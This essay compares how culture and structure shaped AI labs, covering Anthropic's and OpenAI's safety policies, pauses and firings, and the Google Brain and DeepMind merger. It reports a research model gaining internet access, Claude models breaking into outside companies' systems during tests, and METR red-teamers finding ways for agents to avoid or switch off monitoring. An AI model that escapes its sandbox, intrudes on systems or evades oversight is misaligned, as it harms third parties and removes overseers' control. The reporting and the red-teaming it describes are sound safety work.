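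The Information reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's directors had approached Anthropic about a merger, with Dario Amodei as a possible chief executive. He declined. Ilya Sutskever, then an OpenAI director, testified in 2025 that he had disliked the idea, that the other directors were more open to it, and that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles. A merger would have been a much better test of culture versus structure, because putting Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI's staff, customers and contracts is fairly close to changing the culture at the top and leaving the rest alone. The approach also suggests that the directors thought Anthropic's leaders could serve OpenAI's mission. But they needed a chief executive within days and few people had run a frontier lab, so they might have approached Amodei regardless of what they thought of Anthropic's values.

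Anthropic's public offering has since changed who can overrule the trust. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's October 2026 filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can do this if the employees vote with them. The founders' special share also lets them outvote outside shareholders on most matters, so an investor who wants a less cautious Anthropic can't easily force it to change. This makes the company a better test of its leaders' beliefs than it was before, because if they now choose profit over caution, they can't blame a shareholder revolt.

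Financial pressure could still explain how the two companies have behaved. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (2026) that Anthropic had signed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz put its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI has made commitments on a comparable scale. OpenAI built its business on ChatGPT's consumer users and Microsoft's data centers, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and programmers and gets chips from Amazon and Google, which are also investors. Business customers may pay more for reliability and discretion than consumers do, so some of what looks like conscientiousness at Anthropic could be an effort to serve its customers well.

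### What the outside graders measured

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the documents in which 12 companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. It used 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first and OpenAI second, one percentage point behind.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
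|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 21% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 27% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% |

Anthropic leads because of its governance score. OpenAI averages about 33 percent over the other three parts, and Anthropic averages 29. Within governance, Anthropic scored 75 percent for having an executive responsible for the policy, while OpenAI scored zero, but OpenAI scored 90 percent for its internal safety advisory group, while Anthropic scored 10.

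Some of the governance points are for risk culture. Anthropic scored 90 percent for encouraging staff to speak up, because it promised an anonymous reporting channel, protection from retaliation, and no use of non-disparagement agreements to keep people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI scored 25 percent because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but didn't promise protection from retaliation. This is the widest gap between the labs on any measure related to culture. For everyday awareness of risk, though, Anthropic got 50 percent for its compulsory information-security training. Elon Musk's xAI got the same score, partly for saying that it might survey its employees.

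All of these scores rate what a document says, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and risks, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. An anonymous channel is also part of a lab's structure. Nobody can learn from the policy whether an engineer who uses the channel expects colleagues to be grateful or annoyed, which is a matter of culture.

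The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, looks at a wider range of evidence, including published safety research and model cards. Its December 2025 AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. OpenAI had risen from a C the previous summer. So two sets of graders with different methods found little difference between the labs, although both relied mostly on what companies choose to publish.

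David Rein, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, spent three weeks at each company trying to defeat the systems it uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR (2026) reported that he found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic, none of which severely undermined the main claims in a report the company had published about sabotage by its models. At OpenAI he worked with Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their access to the company's code and interviews with about a dozen of its staff, which led to a 61-page internal report. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that, when the exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. According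 to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not checked the fixes.

METR spent the same length of time testing at each company, which is about as close to a matched comparison as the public evidence gets. OpenAI seems to come out worse, but the assignments differed. At Anthropic, METR tested a subset of the systems and could judge the results against claims the company had already published. At OpenAI, the main questions were how much agent activity the company monitored at all and whether agents could switch the monitoring off. OpenAI's exercise also came about four months later, when models in general were more capable.

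METR's other October review concerned Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Their only evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

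METR examined monitoring systems at both companies and a written argument at one. Culture would show up in these exercises only indirectly, for example in whether engineers volunteered weaknesses before Rein found them, or in how many days each company took to fix what he reported. It would be useful for METR to publish that information. Both labs let Rein, an outsider, attack their monitoring and tell the public that he had succeeded, which is evidence against the idea that only one of them tolerates scrutiny.

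### The pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) offers a different sort of evidence, because it lets readers compare the company with how it was earlier. The founders stayed in charge throughout, so large changes in the policy are less likely to come from a change of people.

Anthropic's RSP of September 2023 defined levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and listed the protections a model would need at each level. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if its models were going to reach a level before the protections were ready. No company had published such a policy before. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar.

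The promise always had an exception. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency," such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy widened the exception so that Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic (2026) lists the later revisions in its public history of the policy.

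| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause commitment, with a narrow exception |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception; tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two separate thresholds for AI that can do AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | The next level of security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No pause commitment; Risk Reports and a safety roadmap |
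| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer wording that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The trust can ask for outside review of Risk Reports |

Anthropic made several of these changes just as a rule was about to constrain it. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and doubled the interval between tests. It said the longer gap would prevent rushed work. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its third safety level eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model held to that standard. On February 10, 2026 it wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had the risks under control. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced both thresholds with a single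 threshold as high as the upper one.

Version 3.0 also dropped the pause. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful companies would take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. It also said that the old rules had given it a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. Holden Karnofsky, by then on Anthropic's staff, led the rewrite. Many of the stronger safeguards, including security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing its models, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" them but does not promise to adopt them alone.

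Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and then came to accept most of it. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they argue that the old promise still had some force, because breaking it would have caused more of a scandal than publishing a report that rates the risk as too high and then justifies releasing the model. Other companies may cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more. They also thought Anthropic should be lobbying harder for laws that bind every company, given its own reasoning that no company can realistically be careful alone.

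The episode favors structure over culture, since Anthropic itself cited competition as the reason. No one has shown that its leaders cared less about catastrophe in 2026 than in 2023. Its circumstances had changed, though, because the models were far more capable, rivals were close, and the company had raised $30 billion twelve days earlier. The result is very close to what one would expect if only profit-maximizers can stay at the frontier.

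As a rough illustration, suppose a company guided by shared beliefs had a 60 percent chance of keeping the promise, and a company that only responded to competition had a 20 percent chance. Dropping the promise would then be twice as likely if structure is the cause (80 percent) as if culture is (40 percent). That would move an undecided reader from 50 percent for culture to about 33 percent.

The way Anthropic dropped the promise, however, counts slightly in favor of culture. It announced the change, explained it at length and lost the trust of some supporters, whereas a company that cared only about appearances could have kept the promise and quietly used the exception. If such openness has a probability of 0.6 under culture and 0.4 under structure, the same reader's probability for culture rises back to 43 percent. It should rise less for someone who thinks a rival or a journalist would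 have exposed the exception anyway.

Believers in Anthropic's culture have a better reply: it never valued pausing for its own sake. Amodei wanted to build GPT-3 as fast as possible and release it slowly. In an October 2026 exchange reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said that setting an example for the industry works much better from the frontier, and defended the new RSP as necessary for flexibility. On this view, version 3.0 followed from what the founders had always believed. That may well be true, in which case people who saw the pause commitment as the heart of Anthropic's culture misread that culture. But a company that believes it must stay at the frontier would act much like one that wants to make money there, so outsiders can do little to test this explanation.

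Anthropic's disclosure practices have lasted better than its willingness to promise a halt. Its rewritten policy keeps the executive who oversees it, the anonymous channel for staff, the yearly third-party check on whether the company follows its own procedures, and the existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Employees with ordinary clearance can read the Risk Reports without redactions. These reports, due every three to six months, must also cover unreleased models that pose significantly greater risks than the public ones and explain why the company went ahead with them. Apart from the weapons protections, which turn away some legitimate biologists as well as dangerous users, none of these measures slows a product down much.

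In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI research. METR based this on extensive private data from Anthropic. Under the 2023 policy, such a finding might have led to an argument about whether to stop. Under version 3.0, reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals on its roadmap, which it says are not hard commitments.

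### OpenAI's pause and its dismissals

Seven months after Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It did so after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had already halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, according to Axios. When work resumed, OpenAI cut its frontier training off from the live internet and built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

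If, as the usual story goes, the cautious people left for Anthropic and the ambitious ones stayed, one would have expected the reverse. A voluntary stop doesn't follow from the profit argument either, unless stopping did little harm to the business, which may have been the case. OpenAI lost eleven days, and a model loose on the internet could have led to lawsuits, drawn in regulators and frightened customers. A short halt to repair a known fault is also much easier to accept than the halt Anthropic had once promised, which could have lasted until its safeguards caught up with its models. The pause shows that OpenAI can stop when something goes wrong, but not whether it would stop for a danger that had not yet materialized.

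Anthropic also had accidents that summer. A misconfiguration connected its security tests to the real internet, and Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during the tests. Mowshowitz records that Anthropic first sent Congress a letter saying the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later walked the letter back. In September, Anthropic published an assessment in which it called the models' behavior misaligned. OpenAI's halt looks like the firmer response, although the events were different and a company can change its procedures without announcing a pause.

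OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Anthropic's Risk Reports serve a similar purpose. The misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight numbered claims, lists the argument's limitations and describes a review before staff may use a new model. On this point, the two companies produce much the same documentation despite their different charters and supposedly different cultures.

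On October 9, 2026, eight days after the pause ended, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

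The dismissals are only weak evidence that OpenAI's culture has turned against its safety staff, as long as it is unclear what the three researchers passed on and how Anthropic has treated employees who did something similar. They do fit with OpenAI's disbanding of several safety teams in earlier years, and with the low mark that Stelling and colleagues gave its framework for protecting people who speak up. But a company with secrets worth hundreds of billions of dollars has a strong reason to punish leaks whatever its staff believe, and Anthropic has the same reason. Anthropic kept the right to veto METR's October review, while OpenAI let METR publish an unflattering account of its monitoring less than two weeks after the firings. The fear about open disagreement expressed in the letter would be easier to check, by asking the safety researchers who remain whether they now keep objections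 to themselves.

### Costly choices and copied ones

In the same October exchange with the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, Amodei listed things that he said had cost Anthropic money over the past year: supporting California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, applying strict filters to biology questions, delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, supporting limits on chip exports, clashing with the Pentagon, and giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Calvin's list included about $500 billion in compute deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the new RSP, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei called the compute and research spending ordinary business and admitted that Anthropic could have handled some of the rest better.

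Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Both lists are also deliberately one-sided, and neither man compiled one for OpenAI. A list for OpenAI would have to include its pauses, and perhaps the powers its Foundation kept in the recapitalization, although the attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in those.

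The labs also copy each other, which makes them harder to compare. OpenAI published its own safety framework about three months after Anthropic's first RSP, and in version 3.0 Anthropic commits to a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost. Suppose that, in the minimum-wage study, Pennsylvania's restaurants had raised their pay because New Jersey's had. A later survey would find no difference between the states, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the law had done nothing. Amodei's strategy of setting an example is meant to get rivals to copy Anthropic in this way. If Anthropic's culture has made the whole industry somewhat more careful, the labs' scores would converge, as they would if the culture had never mattered.

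Chip export controls may be more informative, because the two labs have diverged on them. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI is withdrawing its support for the controls while Anthropic continues to back them. Both companies compete with Chinese labs and would benefit if those labs couldn't get advanced chips, so that shared interest can't explain why only Anthropic still argues for the controls. Differences in their relations with chipmakers or the White House might explain it. A record of what each company stood to lose by its position would show whether Anthropic is accepting a loss for the sake of a belief or has less at stake.

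## Google Brain and DeepMind under one owner, 2014 to 2023

From 2014 to 2023 Google owned both Google Brain and DeepMind, and people who worked in them describe nearly opposite habits. Because the two labs had the same shareholders and finances, it should be easier to attribute differences in their conduct to culture than it is with Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two have different owners, which could explain almost any difference between them.

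In May 2023, The Verge's newsletter *Inside Google’s AI culture clash* called Google Brain and DeepMind "independent fiefdoms with totally different cultures." Brain, under Jeff Dean, worked from the bottom up and published freely, while DeepMind, under its co-founder Demis Hassabis, worked from the top down and required researchers to get approval before submitting a paper. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Hassabis ran the merged lab until August 2026, when he became its chairman and Dean left Google.

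### How each lab chose and published its work

Dean (2017) wrote in *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research* that Brain's researchers set their own agendas because the hardest problems in machine learning called for the broadest search for ideas. Some worked on Google's products, but much of the team tried to advance machine learning in general. Dean measured success largely in papers. Brain had published hundreds in a few years, and conferences accepted them at rates well above average. A third of its 2017 papers had a co-author from another institution. Brain also took more than 50 interns a year and aimed to get their work into top conferences. In 2016 it began a one-year residency for people who wanted to learn research, and the first 27 residents wrote more than 40 papers that top conferences accepted.

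Dean's post was also an advertisement for recruits. Brian Kihoon Lee, a Brain researcher whom Google laid off in January 2023, confirmed this freedom in *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), an essay on his blog, Modern Descartes. For some time, he wrote, Google linked researchers' promotions to outside recognition of their work, so anyone who wanted to be promoted had a reason to publish. Lee's team applied machine learning to smell, which has little to do with selling advertisements, and he thought Google paid for it partly because prestigious research helped it hire engineers.

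A promotion rule backed Brain's best-known norm. Lee's account is consistent with two explanations. The senior researchers on the promotion committees may have written into the rule what they already valued, or the rule may have taught newcomers to value it.

DeepMind's leaders chose more of the targets. Reuters interviewed more than 30 current and former DeepMind employees and investors for an investigation republished by bdnews24 (2025). Before Google bought it, DeepMind was following a ten-year plan to develop an AI agent as intelligent as a rodent, and its founders asked potential recruits whether they wanted to "build brains." Later, Hassabis told staff to look for problems big enough that solving one could win a Nobel Prize, though Google says a Nobel was never an end in itself. According to The Verge, he set up teams to tackle particular challenges. Projects that interested him less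 could make little progress. More than 20 researchers and engineers worked on using AI for financial trading, an idea that grew out of talks with the asset manager BlackRock. Former employees said that markets proved difficult even for AI and that Hassabis's focus was elsewhere.

DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee met every two weeks to assess projects, papers and collaborations. Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, describe a rotating membership of machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and security and policy staff, who could suggest that a team change or slow its work. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts before releasing it. The company had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but the experts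 persuaded it to publish them with clear confidence scores. The committee then endorsed releasing the code and a free database, which grew to more than 200 million structures.

These accounts come from executives describing a success, and they leave out the delays. Researchers complained of having to "battle through layers of internal approval" before submitting a paper, according to The Verge. Still, in the case DeepMind documented best, its review ended in a very open release. DeepMind also published a great deal. *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023) cites an analysis by the search startup Zeta Alpha in which DeepMind accounted for 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, behind only Meta and the rest of Google.

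Brain's researchers were less free than its reputation suggests. Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters in December 2020 that Google had added a "sensitive topics" review to its standard check of papers for trade secrets and similar problems. Scientists had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying certain subjects, including bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. A manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone," and they removed all references to Google's products from their paper. The same month, Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team, left after a dispute over a paper on language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

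Google Brain and DeepMind differed in who chose the research problems and probably in how many people had to approve a paper, but neither lab was simply open or closed.

### Different terms from the same owner

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and has never disclosed the price. Three people told Reuters it was about $650 million, and other published figures go as low as $400 million. According to a review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Facebook had offered more, but Demis Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. In a 2024 documentary, Hassabis said the sale to Google had let DeepMind "run independently, in London," and do pure research without dealing with products. Brain had started inside Google and had no such arrangement.

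The two labs' accounts were separate too. Google reorganized in 2015 under a holding company, Alphabet, which later reported DeepMind under Other Bets, its category for ventures outside Google's main business. Alphabet did not move DeepMind into its corporate costs until January 2023, when it cited closer collaboration with the other divisions.

| | Google Brain | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Source of projects | Mostly individual researchers | Often goals chosen by its leaders |
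| Checks on papers | Google's standard review, plus one for sensitive topics from 2020 | Internal approvals and a review committee |
| What won praise | Conference papers and outside recognition | Progress on a few very large problems |
| Main base | Mountain View, California | London |
| Place in Alphabet's accounts | Part of Google | Other Bets, until January 2023 |

DeepMind had revenue of more than $7.8 billion over the five years to 2024, but Reuters found no sign that any of it came from outside Alphabet. Smith notes that DeepMind had been profitable since 2020. But a company's profit depends heavily on what its owner decides to pay when the owner is also its only big customer.

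MobileSyrup, summarizing a report by The Information, wrote that some Google staff, including people at Brain, resented DeepMind's low revenue and its "special status," which let it work for years without results. DeepMind had also failed to finish a video recommendation system for YouTube. The report mentions the time difference between London and California and quarrels with YouTube over sharing data, so the failure may not be due to London scientists looking down on products. Participants in Weber and Camerer's merger experiments also blamed their new colleagues for problems caused by their circumstances.

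Dean, Lee and Reuters don't report how Google divided its AI chips between Brain and DeepMind, which is the largest gap in the record. Brain had helped create Google's own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and DeepMind used its parent's hardware. The division could have mattered as much as anybody's management style. The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) reports that in the merged lab, access to chips affects which projects researchers pursue, which leaders they side with and how fast they work. If Brain was similar, its researchers could choose their own questions, but their access to chips limited which ones they could answer.

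The labs also hired in different places. A former employee told Smith that DeepMind "bought academia," taking professors and graduates who would otherwise have stayed in universities. Brain recruited mainly in California, where researchers who disliked taking orders could presumably change employers without moving, so its managers may have had to give them more freedom.

Comparing the two labs within the same city would better test whether the local job market explains the difference in how often they published. Google Research's *Google Brain Team* lists small Brain groups in London and Montreal, and DeepMind also opened an office in Montreal. If Brain's London researchers published as often as their colleagues in California, and more often than DeepMind's researchers in London, the local job market would be a poor explanation. Author lists from old conference papers would give a rough count.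 Researchers chose which lab to join, however, so the difference could still come from who joined each one.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave

When Google created Alphabet in 2015, Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a standalone company within it. Executives including Ruth Porat, then in charge of Alphabet's finances, objected that AI was too strategic to let go and that DeepMind had only one customer, Google. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, Hassabis and other leaders told the staff that they planned to break away anyway. Talks over independence failed in 2021. DeepMind's staff heard in April, and The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* covered the failure in May.

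Several people told Reuters that Hassabis believed only a lab detached from Google's profit motive could develop AI responsibly. Amodei reached a similar conclusion at OpenAI. Both men led researchers who broadly shared their views, and both thought shared views were not enough without control of the organization. Amodei could leave and start again with his colleagues, but Hassabis had already sold his company and could not take it with him. People who know Hassabis also say he considers himself the scientist best placed to develop AI safely, so his ambition and his concern about safety are as hard to separate as Amodei's.

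The campaign for independence makes DeepMind a worse comparison for Brain. DeepMind's leaders hoped for independence for about six of the nine years, which gave them reasons to stay away from Google's products and build a separate reputation. DeepMind objected to a "powered by DeepMind" label on products it had helped to make. Reuters's sources say Hassabis looked for ways for the lab to make its mark partly to help the bid for independence, so the negotiation with Alphabet may have influenced even its pursuit of Nobel-level research.

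If DeepMind's practices were only bargaining tactics, they should have faded after it lost, when it had nothing left to bargain for. Its review committee was still meeting in September 2022, but the lab kept less of its distance from products. In Alphabet's *2022 Q4 Earnings Transcript*, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that DeepMind had been "increasingly working across groups" for the past few years. This mixed record fits a combination of conviction and tactics, though it may only mean that Google tolerated a committee more easily than a lab that stayed away from its products.

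### Transformers, AlphaGo and AlphaFold

Each lab's most famous work seems to match its habits. Brain employees helped invent the Transformer, which Google published in 2017 and which underlies the GPT models and most later chatbots. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in March 2016, and AlphaFold earned Hassabis and a colleague a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. These examples could suggest that curious people left alone find general tools while well-directed teams achieve specific goals, but they don't establish it.

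An observer could have predicted much the same results at DeepMind from the founders' earlier interests. Hassabis was one of England's best young chess players, helped design a hit computer game as a teenager and later took a doctorate in neuroscience. In 2013, before Google owned DeepMind, the lab built a program that could outplay people at some Atari games, and AlphaGo continued that work on games.

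AlphaFold also reflected DeepMind's bet on games, in a way. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues explain that protein folding appealed to DeepMind because it had a clear measure of success and a contest, held every two years, in which entrants predict structures that scientists have only recently discovered. DeepMind would probably have liked such a problem regardless of how it approved papers.

Brain's research also suited Google's business, since Google makes much of its money by interpreting text. Lee offers what he calls the catalyst theory of why Google gave the research away. Publishing important work on language encouraged the whole field to improve technology Google wanted anyway, and few other companies had enough users and computing power to profit from those improvements on the same scale. On this account, open publication was a reasonable business policy, at least until OpenAI's alliance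 with Microsoft created a rival that could profit just as much. If Lee is right, Brain's norm of openness conflicted little with Google's commercial interests before 2022, so its survival until then is weak evidence that the norm influenced Brain independently of those interests.

Judging the labs by their greatest successes also makes whatever norms they had look effective. The Transformer paper was one of hundreds that Brain published. DeepMind's directed teams produced AlphaGo but also the trading project. Crediting the norms for these successes would require a list of everything each lab started, including the projects it abandoned, and a rough idea of what each one cost.

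DeepMind's top-down research also benefited from the bottom-up Google Brain's habit of publishing. The 2020 version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's best result, relied on attention, the technique central to the Transformer.

Lee argues that Brain's "freewheeling, bottom-up, researcher-centric culture" produced its breakthroughs, and that managers with business degrees would have put an end to them. DeepMind complicates his argument, because Hassabis directed it firmly and it made breakthroughs too. Both labs had an owner willing to pay for years of research without asking for much revenue, and that patience may explain more of their success than either style of management. Testing this would require a third lab with similar researchers and an impatient owner.

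### Why neither lab released a ChatGPT first

Hassabis has said that Google Brain, Google Research and DeepMind produced about 90 percent of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*. Even if that is generous, both labs knew how to build a chatbot. By the fall of 2022 Google had a conversational model called LaMDA and DeepMind had one called Sparrow. But OpenAI, using Google's Transformer, released ChatGPT to the public that November.

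The two labs had different cultures but the same result, so their common owner is an obvious possible cause. Google had a search business to protect, and a good chatbot might replace searches that carried advertising. A chatbot that gave wrong answers would also embarrass the company. A founder who had left DeepMind told Smith that a large listed company worries about releasing anything imperfect. The *Book review* partly blames Pichai's focus on the nearer term and Google's founders, who understood the future of AI better but had stepped back from the company.

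Google's not releasing a product like ChatGPT first is weak evidence that its position held it back, because most other labs did not do so either. Suppose six labs had been equally able to release one, two of them Google's. With no special reluctance at Google, the chance that another company's lab would come first is four in six, or 67 percent. If Google's position made an early release very unlikely, the chance might be 95 percent. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, enough to move an undecided reader from 50 to 59 percent. Reluctance to release a model was also not unique to Google, since Amodei had wanted to hold GPT-3 back while he was at OpenAI.

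A cultural explanation is still possible, because the labs were more alike than people usually suggest. Brain's researchers won promotion through outside recognition and DeepMind's leaders wanted a Nobel, and building a customer service bot would have earned neither. If both labs had adopted the values of university science, that shared culture could have stopped them from building products as effectively as an order from Pichai could. Comparing the two labs can't show the effect of something they shared, just as comparing two restaurants in New Jersey couldn't have shown the effect of the state's minimum wage.

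If researchers asked to release a chatbot and executives refused, Google was the obstacle, but if hardly anyone asked, the labs' own values are the likelier reason they held back. Lee reports that many people left Brain because they thought Google was holding back groundbreaking research, which suggests that at least some of them wanted to release more. Smith counts twenty researchers behind Google's milestone papers who had left over eight years, some to found companies such as Character.AI, which makes chatbots. Arthur Mensch left DeepMind because he thought it "not innovative enough," and his new company, Mistral, released a language model within three months. These people had the same training after they left and soon released products, which suggests that Google had been the obstacle. But they were also the people most eager to release products, and a startup with no search business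 had far less to lose.

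## What changed after Google merged the two labs

In April 2023, Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind, putting their researchers under one chief executive and one set of rules. Most of them stayed, so the merger can show which habits survived a change in structure. If culture shapes behavior independently of structure, Brain's researchers should have kept choosing their own problems and publishing freely for some time, while DeepMind's kept working toward large goals that their leaders set. If structure determines behavior, the two groups should have become alike fairly quickly once they shared bosses, budgets and rules.

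However, a rule can make two groups look alike without changing what either of them wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that former Brain researchers each published three papers a year before the merger and former DeepMind researchers two, and that a new approval process then halved both figures. The gap would shrink from one paper to half a paper, but the former Brain researchers would still publish 50 percent more. A better measure would be something the rule leaves to individuals, such as how many papers they submit for approval.

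Convergence could also come from culture, because people who work together pick up one another's habits. Researchers who strongly dislike the new arrangements may also leave, making those who remain look more alike. A difference that lasted for years under common rules would therefore be better evidence for culture than convergence would be for structure. But reporting since 2023 has seldom separated Google DeepMind's people by which lab they came from.

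### The terms of the merger

Google announced the merger on April 20, 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hassabis (2023), who became chief executive of the combined lab, told his staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that they needed to work faster, collaborate more closely and "simplify the way we make decisions." Zoubin Ghahramani, from Brain, joined the research leadership but reported to Koray Kavukcuoglu, a longtime DeepMind executive. Kavukcuoglu also led a new scientific board that would oversee research and include people from both labs.

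Jeff Dean, who had run Google's AI research, became chief scientist and reported to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Two people familiar with the change said Dean was moving out of management and would not oversee large teams (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). James Manyika, another Google executive, took over the rest of Google Research, which kept its work on quantum computing, health, climate, privacy and responsible AI.

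On paper, DeepMind had acquired Brain. DeepMind's leaders got authority over Brain's researchers and took on Google's commercial goals at the same time. Hassabis's memo promised products that would improve billions of lives, and he added a vice president of product, Eli Collins, to his leadership team. If DeepMind's culture had simply spread, the merged lab would probably have kept its distance from Google's products, as DeepMind had.

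The memo gave no figures for the computing power each lab brought. In a February 2026 interview with Fortune's editor, Hassabis said that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). Training a very large model ties up many chips for a long time, so two labs that split the supply might both lose to a rival that concentrates its own. Google would have had this reason to merge the labs even if their cultures had been identical.

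The timing makes it harder to isolate the merger's effects. Google merged the labs because OpenAI had got ahead, so outside pressure rose at about the same time as the reporting lines changed. Alba and Love noted that by the day of the announcement, workers were already complaining that Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms in its rush to catch up. Some of what happened next would probably have happened even if the labs had stayed separate. The structure also changed again later, when Google brought together all its teams working on AI models, including a Responsible AI team, according to The Decoder.

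### Gemini's claim on people and chips

The merged lab's main project was Gemini, a family of models that Google uses in its chatbot, search engine and business services. By April 2025, teams working on Gemini products had better access to resources than research teams, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, an account of a Financial Times article. That year Pichai also made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect and told him to build Gemini into the company's products. Current and former staff told Fortune (2026) that the lab had become more tightly organized around improving and selling Gemini. Some researchers thought this was displacing the open-ended science that had once attracted academics.

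Google enforced the priority mainly through its allocation of chips. According to CNBC reporting summarized in The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*, Google divides its computing capacity among research teams, products and cloud customers years in advance, although the priorities can shift with little notice. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* describes a deal that gives one of those customers, Anthropic, five gigawatts of Google's chip capacity over five years, while Google's own researchers queue for what is left. Google did not dispute this queueing, and pointed out that the whole industry is short of computing power.

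A researcher who drops a side project because the chips went to Gemini, or to a rival that pays for them, may still hold the same views about how to do science. An outsider who looked only at the projects would see a decline in Brain's practice of letting researchers choose their own problems, and might conclude that researchers no longer believed in it.

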